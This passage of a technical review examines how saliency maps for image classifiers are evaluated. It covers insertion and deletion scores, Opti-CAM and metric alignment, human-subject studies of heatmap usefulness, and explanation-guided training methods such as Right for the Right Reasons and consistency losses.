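Average drop tests a single masked picture, and the result depends on how bright each region of the map is. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two scores that use only the ranking of the pixels. For the deletion score, they remove pixels, most important first, and plot the probability of the class as the picture disappears. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly and leave a small area under the curve. For the insertion score, they start from a picture without detail and add pixels in the same order, so a faithful map should give a fast rise and a large area.

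*Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) writes the area under each curve as an average over steps. Let $x_s^{+}$ be the picture with only its $s$ most important pixels visible and $x_s^{-}$ the picture with only those pixels removed. With $P_c$ for the class probability and $S$ for the number of steps,

$$\mathrm{Ins} = \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} P_c(x_s^{+}), \qquad \mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} P_c(x_s^{-}).$$

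On the duck grid, each step adds or removes one cell, and the scores use the share of the full logit that remains instead of the probability. The class activation map ranks the centre cell first and the three water cells next. Adding cells in that order raises the share to 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, where it stays for the other five steps, so the insertion score is 0.87. Removing cells in the same order gives a deletion score of 0.13. A person might rank the duck's head second instead. The cell with the head is zero in both feature maps, so adding or removing it leaves the share unchanged and delays the water cells by one step. The insertion score falls to 0.80 and the deletion score rises to 0.20, so the more plausible map is worse on both.

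On real pictures, plain patches and blurring both have the drawbacks mentioned earlier, so Petsiuk and colleagues use a different method for each score. For insertion, they start with a heavily blurred picture and restore detail piece by piece, because an oval region on a plain canvas could make the classifier report a balloon. For deletion, they set the removed pixels to a constant value.

### Choosing the map that keeps the class score high

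If a good map is one that keeps the class score high when it masks the picture, one could search for that map directly. Opti-CAM, which Zhang, Torres and colleagues published in a journal in 2024, does this separately for each picture. Like CAM and Grad-CAM, it adds up weighted feature maps, but it finds the weights by trial and improvement:

1. Run the picture $x$ through the classifier and record the feature maps $A^k$ of one layer. The classifier itself stays fixed throughout.
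2. Give each feature map an adjustable number $u_k$. Softmax turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1.
3. Add up the weighted feature maps, enlarge the result to the size of the picture and rescale it.
4. Multiply the picture by this map, run the masked picture through the classifier and read off the logit of the class.
5. Adjust the numbers $u_k$ to raise that logit, and repeat from step 2.

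In symbols, with $n$ for the enlarging and rescaling and $\odot$ for pixel-by-pixel multiplication, the method looks for

$$u^{*} = \arg\max_u \; S_c\big(x \odot n(M_u)\big), \qquad M_u = \sum_k \mathrm{softmax}(u)_k \, A^k.$$

Score-CAM also masks the picture with feature maps, but it tests them one at a time, while Opti-CAM chooses all the weights together. Other methods, such as extremal perturbation, optimise the mask itself, pixel by pixel. Extremal perturbation needs extra constraints to limit the search. Opti-CAM's search is already much more limited, because it can only combine feature maps that the network has produced.

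The search can be solved exactly on the duck grid. Suppose that dimming a block of pixels by half also halves the cell above it. Plain CAM weights the bird and water maps equally, which gives brightness 1 in the centre and 0.5 along the bottom. Masking with this map lowers the logit from 10/9 to 7/9, a drop of 30%. Opti-CAM would give the water map twice the weight of the bird map, so all four cells would have brightness 1 and the logit would stay at 10/9.

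This map is the best possible mask, but it no longer represents the score accurately, because it has only a quarter of its mass on the bird, which contributed 40% of the logit. Average drop rewards a map for finding everything the classifier needs, but not for showing how much each part contributed.

Zhang, Torres and colleagues tested Opti-CAM on ImageNet's validation pictures. For ResNet-50 they report these results, in percent:

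| Method | Average drop (lower is better) | Average gain (higher is better) | Average increase (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 12.2 | 17.6 | 44.4 | 66.3 | 14.7 |
| Score-CAM | 8.6 | 26.6 | 56.7 | 65.7 | 16.3 |
| Extremal perturbation | 38.1 | 9.5 | 22.5 | 70.7 | 15.0 |
| Opti-CAM | 1.5 | 68.8 | 92.8 | 62.0 | 19.7 |

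Opti-CAM is far ahead on the first three scores. It also did well on the transformer ViT-B, where its average drop was 0.6% and Grad-CAM's was 69.4%. But its search is slow, taking 16.05 seconds on that network in Torres Figueroa's timings, compared with 0.14 seconds for Grad-CAM. The numbers are comparable only within one study. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, 2021) reports an average drop of 32.99% for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, nearly three times the figure in the table.

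### Optimising for the test

The obvious objection is that Opti-CAM optimises nearly the same quantity that the first three scores measure. The quantities differ because the search maximises the logit, while the scores use the probability, which also depends on the other classes. Sicre, a member of the team, says in the slides *Visual interpretability* that average drop, gain and increase are aligned with the method's objective.

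Optimising for a score is not wrong in itself. If average drop measured faithfulness perfectly, the map with the lowest drop would be the best explanation, no matter how anyone had found it. The result also shows that some mixture of the classifier's own feature maps can mask a picture and keep nearly all of the classifier's confidence. Optimising a mask does not guarantee the lowest drop, since extremal perturbation does this and has a drop of 38.1%.

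The comparison with Grad-CAM is weaker evidence, though. Grad-CAM computes its weights without testing masked pictures, so the large gap between the two methods mostly shows that the search succeeded. Methods can be optimised for any score in this way. *Metric-Guided Synthesis of Class Activation Mapping* (2025) presents a program that constructs formulas for the weights to do well on whichever score the user picks.

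The 92.8% average increase is also a little suspicious, because it means that on nearly every picture the classifier was more confident after masking than before. If the map only marked what the classifier had used in the original, there would be no particular reason for masking to raise confidence so often. Sicre compares the search to making adversarial examples, which are pictures altered to change a classifier's output. Restricting the search to mixtures of feature maps must limit this effect, but we cannot tell from the scores by how much.

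Scores that the method did not optimise are a fairer test. On ResNet-50, Opti-CAM had the worst insertion and deletion results of the seven methods the team compared. The team responds that these scores favour small, compact maps, whereas Opti-CAM's maps are more spread out. Sicre adds that both scores are computed on pictures unlike the classifier's training data, which is true, but it is also true of a picture multiplied by a heatmap.

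The point about compact maps is only partly convincing. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) agrees that deletion favours maps that pick out important regions sharply, but finds that insertion favours spread-out maps, because they include useful secondary information. Opti-CAM should then have scored badly on deletion and well on insertion. On VGG-16 it did the opposite, coming second of the seven on deletion and second to last on insertion.

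## The view that a good explanation is one people can use

Neither a localisation score nor a recognition score involves the person who will look at the heatmap. Some researchers think this leaves out the main thing, because people have to understand an explanation for it to explain anything. Biessmann and Refiano (2019), in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, argue that the definition of interpretability depends on a human observer, so researchers have to test maps on people. There is also a practical reason to do so. Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, cite evidence that maps which make no sense to people can make them distrust even an accurate classifier.

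Tests on people involve different tasks. In a rating test, people say how good a map seems to them. In a naming test, they see only the highlighted pixels and try to name the class. In an error test, they use the map to judge whether the classifier is right, or to predict what it will do. The study of wolves and huskies was close to an error test, because the students had to work out what the classifier was using and whether to trust it. Only an error test requires people to assess the classifier. A map can do well in rating and naming tests just by giving a clear view of the picture.

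### Feature CAM and the edge drawing

In *Feature CAM*, Clement, Yang and Cheng (2024) distinguish "human interpretability" from "machine interpretability". They measure machine interpretability with a recognition score, the classifier's confidence in the masked picture. To measure human interpretability, they surveyed 25 graduate students in computing science, who saw one map at a time and tried to match it to the right photograph from a small pool. The students also rated from 0 to 6 how well each map interpreted the original picture.

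With existing Grad-CAM-family maps, 48% of the students found the right photograph, and the average rating was 1.02. With the best version of Feature CAM, the figures were 96% and 4.05. Machine interpretability hardly changed. On InceptionV3, a large CNN, average confidence was 97% on the full pictures, 97% with Grad-CAM's mask and 98% with the mask from the version the students rated highest. Clement and colleagues conclude that people can interpret their maps three to four times better than the existing ones.

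The improvement came from a simple addition. In its basic form, Feature CAM computes

$$k\,F(x) + M_c(x), \qquad k = 0.25,$$

where $M_c$ is an ordinary heatmap for class $c$ and $F(x)$ is an edge drawing of the picture $x$. A separate neural network, trained to find edges, makes the drawing. (Some versions mix part of the photograph into the drawing, and others multiply the heatmap by a negative of it.)

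The edge drawing contains no information about the classifier. If we replaced the classifier with one that recognises ducks only by their ponds, $F(x)$ would stay the same. $F(x)$ is also the same for every class, so it can't help explain why a classifier preferred "duck" to "hen", although Clement and colleagues describe their maps as more class-discriminative.

The drawing itself makes the matching test easier. A blurred patch across the lower half of a picture could belong to a duck, a boat or a bridge, but anyone can match the outline of a duck to a photograph of one, probably without a heatmap. The survey had no control condition, such as the drawing alone or the drawing over a random heatmap, so the rise from 48% to 96% is poor evidence that the students understood the classifier better.

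### Naming the class from a twentieth of the picture

Müller and colleagues ran a more careful naming test, in which people and a classifier saw exactly the same pixels. They took 60 photographs from Places365, a large collection of scenes. Twenty showed objects (lighthouses and windmills), twenty showed indoor scenes (offices and dining rooms) and twenty showed landscapes (deserts and wheat fields). They made four masks for each photograph, and each mask left 5% of the picture visible on a black background:

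- **Gaze:** the areas where 25 people in an earlier study had looked while classifying the full picture.
- **Drawing:** the areas that those people had outlined as most relevant.
- **Grad-CAM:** the highest values of a Grad-CAM map for ResNet-152, a CNN trained on Places365.
- **XRAI:** the highest values of a map for the same network by XRAI, a method that scores single pixels and then combines the scores over regions of similar pixels.

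In the first experiment, 24 people saw a class name for one second and then a masked picture, and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. They made errors on 6.0% of the gaze pictures, 7.1% of the drawing pictures, 9.5% of the Grad-CAM pictures and 13.2% of the XRAI pictures. But the task allowed people to rule out a class name without recognising the object. For example, someone who saw "desert" and then a dark square could answer correctly without knowing that the square was a computer screen.

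Müller and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 24 new people, using the most similar class as the wrong label each time, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse. They also gave the masked pictures to the ResNet and counted how often the right class was among its top five guesses out of 365 classes.

| Pictures | Result | Gaze | Drawing | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | People's errors | 4.0% | 4.2% | 15.0% | 7.5% |
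| Objects | ResNet correct | 35% | 80% | 30% | 50% |
| Indoor scenes | People's errors | 6.2% | 9.0% | 6.0% | 16.2% |
| Indoor scenes | ResNet correct | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Landscapes | People's errors | 12.9% | 10.4% | 15.0% | 19.4% |
| Landscapes | ResNet correct | 5% | 15% | 15% | 0% |

People and the ResNet largely agreed about the two computed maps. Both did better with XRAI on objects and with Grad-CAM on landscapes. Grad-CAM often showed the lower part of a lighthouse or windmill, although the top distinguishes them. In dining rooms it tended to pick the dishes on the table, which identify the room, while XRAI picked chair seats, table legs and windows.

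The masks people made by gaze and by drawing worked equally well for human viewers, but on objects the ResNet recognised 80% of the drawing pictures and only 35% of the gaze pictures. The drawings even did better than both maps computed from the ResNet itself. Müller and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the gaze masks hindered the network because they consisted of scattered blobs with sharp edges, which people can easily ignore.

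The disagreement is large, but the agreement is less certain than it sounds. The ResNet recognised no indoor scenes from 5% of the picture, and Grad-CAM's lead on landscapes is three pictures recognised out of twenty, against none. When Müller and colleagues showed the network more of each picture, XRAI became the best method for indoor scenes, with about 90% correct once the masks showed more than 30% of the picture. They did not test people with the larger masks.

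Thirty-two of the participants also rated, from 1 to 10, how well each masked picture showed its class. The ratings closely tracked the naming errors. On objects, XRAI averaged 8.6 and Grad-CAM 6.7, while on indoor scenes XRAI averaged 4.5 and Grad-CAM 7.2. Ratings can therefore be an easy substitute for a naming test, at least when people have just done the naming. However, people were rating the visible pixels, not what those pixels reveal about the network.

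### When the surroundings help people too

Müller and colleagues found that people generally recognised scenes better from areas chosen by other people, but Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Dissonance Between Human and Machine Understanding*, had found that a network could choose better. They cut each of 300 ImageNet photographs into 50 segments and asked crowd workers to click on the segments that helped them identify the named object, starting with the most important. They then ranked the same segments by their importance to three networks using SHAP, which uses game theory to divide a prediction among parts of the input.

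Other workers uncovered one segment at a time and tried to guess the object, without knowing who or what had chosen the order. They recognised 62 pictures within the first five segments when the order came from Inception-ResNet-V2, but only 33 when people had chosen it.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues attribute this to context. In a photograph of women in kimonos, people chose segments of the garment, while the network also used faces and hands. These background cues make it easier to guess that the coloured cloth is a kimono. People may use such cues without realising it, and so leave them out when asked which parts matter.

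Context can't be the whole explanation. The other two networks also chose a lot of it, but workers recognised only 21 pictures within five segments with Inception-V3's order and 16 with VGG19's. In a photograph of a boathouse, the networks picked the sky, river and grass, and the human order worked better because it showed the boathouse. The advantage also depended on how long the workers could keep looking. By the end of the task, they had recognised the most pictures with VGG19's order (244 of 300) and the fewest with the human order (217).

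Differences in how people chose regions probably explain much of the conflict with the later study. Müller and colleagues point out that people asked to rank ready-made segments for a named object will naturally click on the object, whereas the gaze and drawing masks in their own experiments included plenty of the surroundings. The workers in 2019 also already knew the object's name, so the regions they chose as helping them identify it may not be the ones that would help a stranger guess it. A person's outline of the important region is therefore an uncertain standard even for what other people need.

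### Happy and angry faces

Biessmann and Refiano chose a task in which finding the object would not help. They showed 62 crowd workers photographs of faces and asked whether each was happy or angry. Each face appeared in ten steps, from 5% to 60% of its pixels, and the workers could also answer "I don't know".

Three methods determined which pixels were shown first: the plain gradient, which is the rate at which the classifier's output changes with each pixel; LRP, the method that had exposed the copyright tag in the horse images; and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it works back through the layers.

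The workers' answers gave a clear ranking, with guided backpropagation best, LRP next and the gradient worst. The differences were greatest when about 15% of the pixels were visible. Biessmann and Refiano then showed the same masked faces to the classifier and found no consistent ranking. They conclude that scores computed without people do not represent what is useful to people.

The classifier was too weak to support such a general conclusion. It got about 59% of the full faces right, while a program that always answered "happy" would have got 61%. There is little reason to expect the accuracy of such a weak classifier on masked faces to separate good maps from bad ones. The human result is also weak evidence that the maps explained the classifier, because guided backpropagation helped people to see emotions that the classifier itself could not recognise.

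In the experiment, workers also tended to repeat the classifier's wrong answers more often with guided backpropagation than with the other methods. Biessmann and Refiano see this as a sign that intuitive explanations lead people to repeat a model's mistakes. Part of the difference may have a simpler cause. When few pixels were visible, workers with guided backpropagation gave a definite answer almost twice as often as those with the gradient, so they had more chances to be wrong as well as right.

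### Catching the classifier's mistakes

Most people who use a classifier can see the whole picture and want to know whether to accept the result. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested this situation with 320 lay users. Each user saw a picture, the predicted class and the classifier's confidence, and decided whether the prediction was right. Some users saw only this information, while others also saw a Grad-CAM map, an extremal perturbation map or the three most similar training pictures from the predicted class.

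Another group saw a heatmap from a program that finds the most eye-catching object in a picture. The program doesn't use the classifier, so its heatmap can't explain the prediction. This group's results show how much of any benefit comes just from pointing at the object.

| What users saw besides the prediction and confidence | Correct decisions, ImageNet | Correct decisions, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
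| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM did no better than the heatmap that ignores the classifier, and the differences among the three kinds of heatmap were not statistically significant. Similar training pictures helped people more than the heatmaps did. On dog breeds, no explanation helped, and extremal perturbation and the training pictures made people significantly less accurate. The tests were hard because the classifier was wrong on two thirds of the pictures, and half of those had been altered to fool it. Someone who answered "wrong" every time would have scored roughly 67%, well above every group on the dog breeds.

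The results look better for heatmaps on ordinary pictures, when each kind of picture is weighted by how often it occurs in practice. On ImageNet, a rule that accepted any prediction above a set confidence level was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and people with heatmaps up to 88.8%. On dog breeds, however, the rule was right 81.1% of the time, and people did worse than the rule with or without heatmaps.

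Nguyen and colleagues also found that people's accuracy correlated poorly with three localisation scores: the pointing game, IoU and the share of boxes with an IoU above 0.5. This is evidence against using the object box to predict whether a map will be useful. The comparison did not include recognition scores, so it does not show how well they would do.

Müller and colleagues offer a reason for such disappointing results. Heatmaps can show where something is, but these users needed to know what it was. People recognise an everyday scene almost instantly, so a map that shows them where to look adds little. If they don't know what a particular breed of dog looks like, they won't learn it from a bright patch on its ear.

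Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested 1,150 people in three realistic scenarios and found that the usefulness of the maps varied widely between scenarios. According to Müller and colleagues, the maps helped people to detect a classifier's biases and work out its visual strategy, but not to understand its failures. This fits the studies of huskies and dog breeds. A person can learn a recurring cue such as snow from a few heatmaps, but an isolated mistake may have no such pattern to learn.

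Heatmaps can also make people trust a classifier more than they should. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested Grad-CAM and three classifiers with built-in explanations on nearly 1,000 people. The explanations increased trust even when the prediction was wrong, and people could not use them to tell right predictions from wrong ones. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* relies on finely graded ratings of vague ideas, and that these ratings vary greatly from person to person. This objection is fair for the ratings but weaker against the finding about wrong predictions, because whether a prediction is wrong doesn't depend on who is judging it.

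### What the newer studies add

Recent user studies have not settled whether explanations help. In *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025), people checked whether a program had aligned two medical images well enough to accept the result. Without help, they were right 54.7% of the time, after weighting the results to match real conditions. An AI model that was right 76% of the time improved their decisions, with or without explanations. People trusted the AI more and found it more helpful when it gave explanations, but they often missed its errors. *HIVE* had also found higher trust and missed errors with image classifiers.

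The most encouraging recent result for heatmaps comes from *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), in which experts used a classifier whose predictions were explained through named concepts that they could correct. Experts who also saw saliency maps were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 75% for those who did not. The paper presents this as a sign that the maps help with decisions, but the sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09, one-tailed). In a separate experiment, lay users seemed to trust the classifier too much.

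In November 2026, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) described the wider research on people working with AI as contradictory. Some studies find large gains and many find none, and explanations need not help. The paper offers a mathematical account of how the same kind of help can produce both results. A person and an AI each have evidence for one of two answers, which the model writes as $\ell_H$ and $\ell_A$. Positive values favour one answer and negative values the other. The person decides by the sign of

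$$w_H\,\ell_H + w_A\,\ell_A,$$

where the weights express how much the person relies on each source. Someone who chose the weights ideally would do at least as well as the better source alone. But the AI may be using cues that the person has already noticed. Someone who overlooks this counts the same cue twice, and a more capable AI can then make the joint decision less accurate.

The model does not include heatmaps, but it suggests a use for them. Suppose a person thinks a distant bird is a duck because it is on a pond, and the classifier agrees. A heatmap with most of its weight on the water would show the person that the classifier relied on the same cue they did. This would work only if the heatmap were faithful and the person knew how to read it.

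### Which question the map should answer

A map may also fail people because it explains something other than what they want to know. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) sorts people's questions by whether they ask "why this class?" or "why this class and not that one?", and by whether the class is narrow, such as "husky", or broad, such as "dog". Most saliency methods address only "why this class?" for a single narrow class, so a person with a different question can easily misread the result.

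Elisha and colleagues adapt existing methods by changing the score that the map explains. To answer "why A and not B?", they apply Grad-CAM to the difference between the two logits, $S_A - S_B$, and leave out the final ReLU so that evidence against A stays visible. To explain a group of classes, they add up the scores of those classes. Changing the score can make a large difference. In the duck network, for example, water has a weight of −1 for "hen", so subtracting the "hen" logit adds 1 to water's weight.

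| Question | Score to explain | Weight for bird | Weight for water | Where the map falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why a duck? | duck | 1 | 1 | 40% on the bird, 60% on the water |
| Why a duck and not a hen? | duck minus hen | 0 | 2 | Entirely on the water |
| Why a bird? | duck plus hen | 2 | 0 | Entirely on the bird |

All three maps are faithful to the same network and photograph, but someone who asked why the picture showed a bird and got the map for "duck" would wrongly conclude that the network needs water to recognise birds. The same mismatch between question and map may have contributed to the poor results on dog breeds. Users had to decide between two similar breeds, but the Grad-CAM maps showed only the evidence for the predicted breed, including features that many dogs share.

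Elisha and colleagues also propose four recognition scores for these questions. Each one works like the deletion score, with steps from 10% to 90% of the picture. For a question such as "why a car and not a truck?", with groups $G_A$ and $G_B$, the effect at each step is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{|G_A|}\sum_{k \in G_A}\big(P_k(x) - P_k(x_\alpha)\big) + \frac{1}{|G_B|}\sum_{j \in G_B}\big(P_j(x_\alpha) - P_j(x)\big)\right],$$

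where $x_\alpha$ is the picture without its top fraction $\alpha$ of pixels. A good map makes the probabilities of the car classes fall and those of the truck classes rise.

When Elisha and colleagues tested ten methods on four networks, Iterated Integrated Attributions, which three of the four researchers had helped to develop, came first on all four scores every time. On ResNet-50 with ImageNet pictures, the four scores put all five methods in the same order. The question people ask therefore seems to matter a good deal for what a map should show, but less for which method to use. Elisha and colleagues call their scheme "human aligned", but they tested it only on classifiers. It is still unknown whether people make better decisions when the map fits their question.

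### Easy to use and false

Researchers who care most about faithfulness reply that a map can be easy to use but false. Müller and colleagues, who argue for testing on people, agree that it would be undesirable to favour methods that make sense to people but misinform them about the network. Zhang, Torres Figueroa and Hermanns (2025) raise the same worry in the title of their paper, *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*. It applies to some of the most successful maps in these experiments. Feature CAM doubled the matching rate with a drawing that is the same for every classifier, and a heatmap that ignored the classifier was as useful as Grad-CAM. Other researchers test directly whether a convincing map changes when the classifier does.

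Faithfulness doesn't guarantee that people will understand a map either. For example, people overlooked the blue padding in the aeroplane pictures. A test on people can reveal this kind of failure, which a recognition score can't detect.

A test of whether people can use an explanation has to be one they would fail if the map were false, which rules out most ratings and naming tasks. Asking people to judge whether a prediction is right is better but still not strict enough, because they can often do it by looking at the picture and ignoring the map. Predicting what the classifier will do with a changed picture is much harder to get right by accident. For example, if a map covered only the duck, people would expect the classifier to be just as sure of the same bird on a lawn. They would be wrong if the classifier could not tell the duck from a hen there.

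## The view that the classifier should be trained to look where people look

If the duck network recognised ducks by the bird alone, most of the conflict described so far would disappear. A faithful map would fall on the bird, a mask that kept only the bird would preserve the class score, and people would find the map sensible. Some researchers therefore want to change the classifier rather than the explanation method. In explanation-guided training, they compute a saliency map for each training picture and correct the network for a bad map as well as a wrong answer.

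Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) give the argument for this view in *Right for the Right Reasons*. If an explanation faithfully describes how a model behaves, then forcing the explanation to agree with expert knowledge should make the behaviour agree with it too. This depends on the explanation being faithful, and it isn't obvious that ordinary saliency maps stay faithful once a network has been trained to improve them.

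### Penalising evidence in the wrong place

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which normally measures only how wrong the class probabilities are. Ross and colleagues added a second term:

$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk} \log p_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} + \lambda \underbrace{\sum_{n,d} \left( A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log p_{nk} \right)^2}_{\text{right reasons}}.$$

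Here $y_{nk}$ is 1 if picture $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_{nk}$ is the network's probability for that class. A person sets $A_{nd}$ to 1 for every pixel $d$ that should not matter. The second term is then large if small changes to those pixels would change the probabilities, and $\lambda$ controls how much this term counts. The full loss also includes a standard penalty on large weights. Ross and colleagues did not require large gradients on the relevant pixels, because a confident classifier may hardly react to small changes even there.

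They tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training pictures, the shade of the square revealed the digit, but in the test pictures it was random. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training pictures right and only 55% of the test pictures. When the squares were marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to roughly match the 96% that the same design achieved on digits without squares. A network that still relied on the squares could not have scored this well, so here the penalty changed what the classifier used.

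Photographs are harder, and marking every irrelevant pixel is expensive. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, used object boxes instead and compared several penalties on two collections of everyday photographs. Two of them show how much the choice matters:

$$L_{\text{share}} = -\frac{\sum_{i,j} B_{ij} M_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}}, \qquad L_{\text{fill}} = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \left| B_{ij} - M_{ij} \right|.$$

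$B_{ij}$ is 1 inside the box and 0 outside, $M$ is the map without its negative values (scaled to a maximum of 1 in the second formula), and $Z$ is the number of positions. The first penalty is the mass share with a minus sign, so the network can use any part of the object. The second pushes the map to fill the whole box evenly, including any background in its corners. The first gave the best mass shares and the second the best IoU.

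A small number of annotations can be enough. With boxes on only 25 photographs, 1% of the training set, the mass share rose by up to 23 percentage points, while the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, fell by 0.3 points. Some networks improved on both measures, but overall Rao and colleagues found a trade-off between localisation and accuracy. They point out that test photographs usually have the same backgrounds as training photographs, so a classifier that ignores the background loses useful evidence.

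### Matching human fixations

A box shows where an object is, but people concentrate on some parts of a scene more than others. Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, trained a vision transformer, Google's ViT-B/16, to match those preferences. The training data were fixation maps for 10,000 photographs from SALICON, a collection that uses mouse activity as a substitute for eye tracking. For the network's own map, Knights used attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all the layers to estimate how much each patch contributes to the final output. The loss has two parts:

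$$L = \mathrm{MSE}(h, h_0) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M, F).$$

The vector $h$ is the summary of the picture from which the network computes its class scores, and $h_0$ is the same vector in the original network. The first term is the mean squared difference between them, which helps preserve what the network had already learned. The second measures how far the attention map $M$ is from the human fixation map $F$. Knights gave both terms equal weight and changed only the attention weights, about a third of the network.

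The tuned network agreed better with people on all five measures. It also did better than a control network trained on fixation maps from the wrong photographs, so the improvement depended on where people had looked in each picture. The original network gave slightly more attention to large objects than to small ones, whereas people do the opposite. Tuning reversed this, although the network still favoured small objects much less than people do.

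Accuracy did not fall. On ImageNet, the data were 222 times as likely if there was no difference in accuracy as if there was one. The factor was 243 on ImageNet pictures with added distortions such as fog and noise, and 89 on ObjectNet, which is designed to control for background, rotation and viewpoint. This is the best evidence that a classifier's map can be made more human-like without reducing accuracy, at least for this transformer. When Knights tried an equivalent procedure on ResNet-50, accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7% and the maps became less human-like.

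The result is weaker evidence that the transformer now recognises objects by what people look at. The first term of the loss penalises any change in the vector that determines the class scores, so training changed the attention map while keeping the decision as close as possible to the original. This partly explains why accuracy stayed the same. If the network had also stopped using backgrounds, one might expect it to improve on ObjectNet, and it did not. Copying the fixation maps could explain the reversed size preference, because the maps contain a preference for small objects and a network that copies them well will pick it up. Knights argues that mere copying can't easily explain the reversal, since the loss has no term for object size, but the network can learn the preference from the maps without one.

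### Keeping the map consistent

Another form of training needs no annotations. Pillai, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning*, start from the idea that if someone flips or crops a picture, the heatmap should flip or crop with it. Let $g(x)$ be the Grad-CAM map of picture $x$ and $T_i$ a random combination of scaling, cropping and flipping. For each picture $x_i$ in a batch, the loss is

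$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\, g(T_i(x_i)))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\, g(T_j(x_j)))/\tau\big)}.$$

The numerator compares the map of the transformed picture with the transformed map of the original picture, which should be the same. The denominator also includes the maps of other pictures, which should be different. The constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates the matching maps from the others. Without the other pictures, a network can satisfy the loss by spreading every map evenly. When Pillai and colleagues left them out, the mass share on ImageNet fell to 39.84%, below the 54.77% of an ordinary ResNet-50.

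With the full loss, the mass share rose to 71.75% and accuracy fell from 76.13% to 74.60%. On four collections of similar classes, such as bird species and aircraft models, accuracy improved slightly. However, Pillai and colleagues also measured the mass share with a different explanation method, the contrastive version of Excitation Backprop, and there it barely moved, from 74.78% to 75.50%. If the network had really shifted its reliance from the background to the object, a second method should probably have shown more of the change. (It did start from a higher share, which left less room.)

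The loss also doesn't refer to the object. When the image is flipped, the duck network's map already flips perfectly, because the pond flips along with the duck. In one of Pillai and colleagues' examples, the ordinary network's map for "dogsled" highlighted the sled, but after consistency training, the map highlighted a dog.

*Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim, 2022) applies a similar idea to damaged pictures. Its method trains a network so that its map for a blurred or discoloured picture matches an ordinary network's map for the clean one. In the paper's user studies, the new maps helped people with their tasks and seemed more truthful to them. But the method assumes that the clean picture's map is correct. Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim accept that the ordinary network's map of a blurred picture shows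 what matters to that network's decision, but they object that it misleads people. By "faithful" they therefore mean faithful to the clean scene, not to the classifier.

### The brain scans

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (October 2026), Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues tested the consistency loss on medical images. They used 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. Each slice showed one of three kinds of brain tumour, which experienced radiologists had outlined. The researchers divided the patients into five groups, or folds, and tested on each in turn after training on the others. All of a patient's slices stayed in the same fold, so the training data never included slices from a test patient.

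For each fold they trained ResNet-50 twice, with and without the consistency loss, and never used the tumour outlines for training. They scored the Grad-CAM maps for localisation and faithfulness. Besides insertion and deletion, they used a region-removal score, which cuts the picture into 70 patches of similar pixels and removes the patches with the highest map values first. These are the averages over the five folds, with standard deviations:

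| Measure | Ordinary training | With consistency loss |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% ± 1.91 | 94.87% ± 1.56 |
| Pointing game | 27.24% ± 3.76 | 36.02% ± 4.00 |
| Mass share | 11.17% ± 1.60 | 18.01% ± 2.70 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.07 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 ± 0.07 | 0.41 ± 0.07 |
| Region removal (higher is better) | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.07 |

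Both localisation scores improved clearly, and they improved for every kind of tumour. Among the faithfulness scores, insertion got better, deletion got worse and region removal stayed the same. Akter and colleagues conclude that better agreement with the tumour should not count as a general improvement in faithfulness.

That conclusion seems right, but the faithfulness scores are also hard to interpret because the two columns describe different networks as well as different maps. Insertion and deletion both rose by 0.05, which would happen if the second network gave somewhat higher probabilities to incomplete pictures, whatever its maps looked like. Both differences are also smaller than the standard deviations. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that faithfulness changed.

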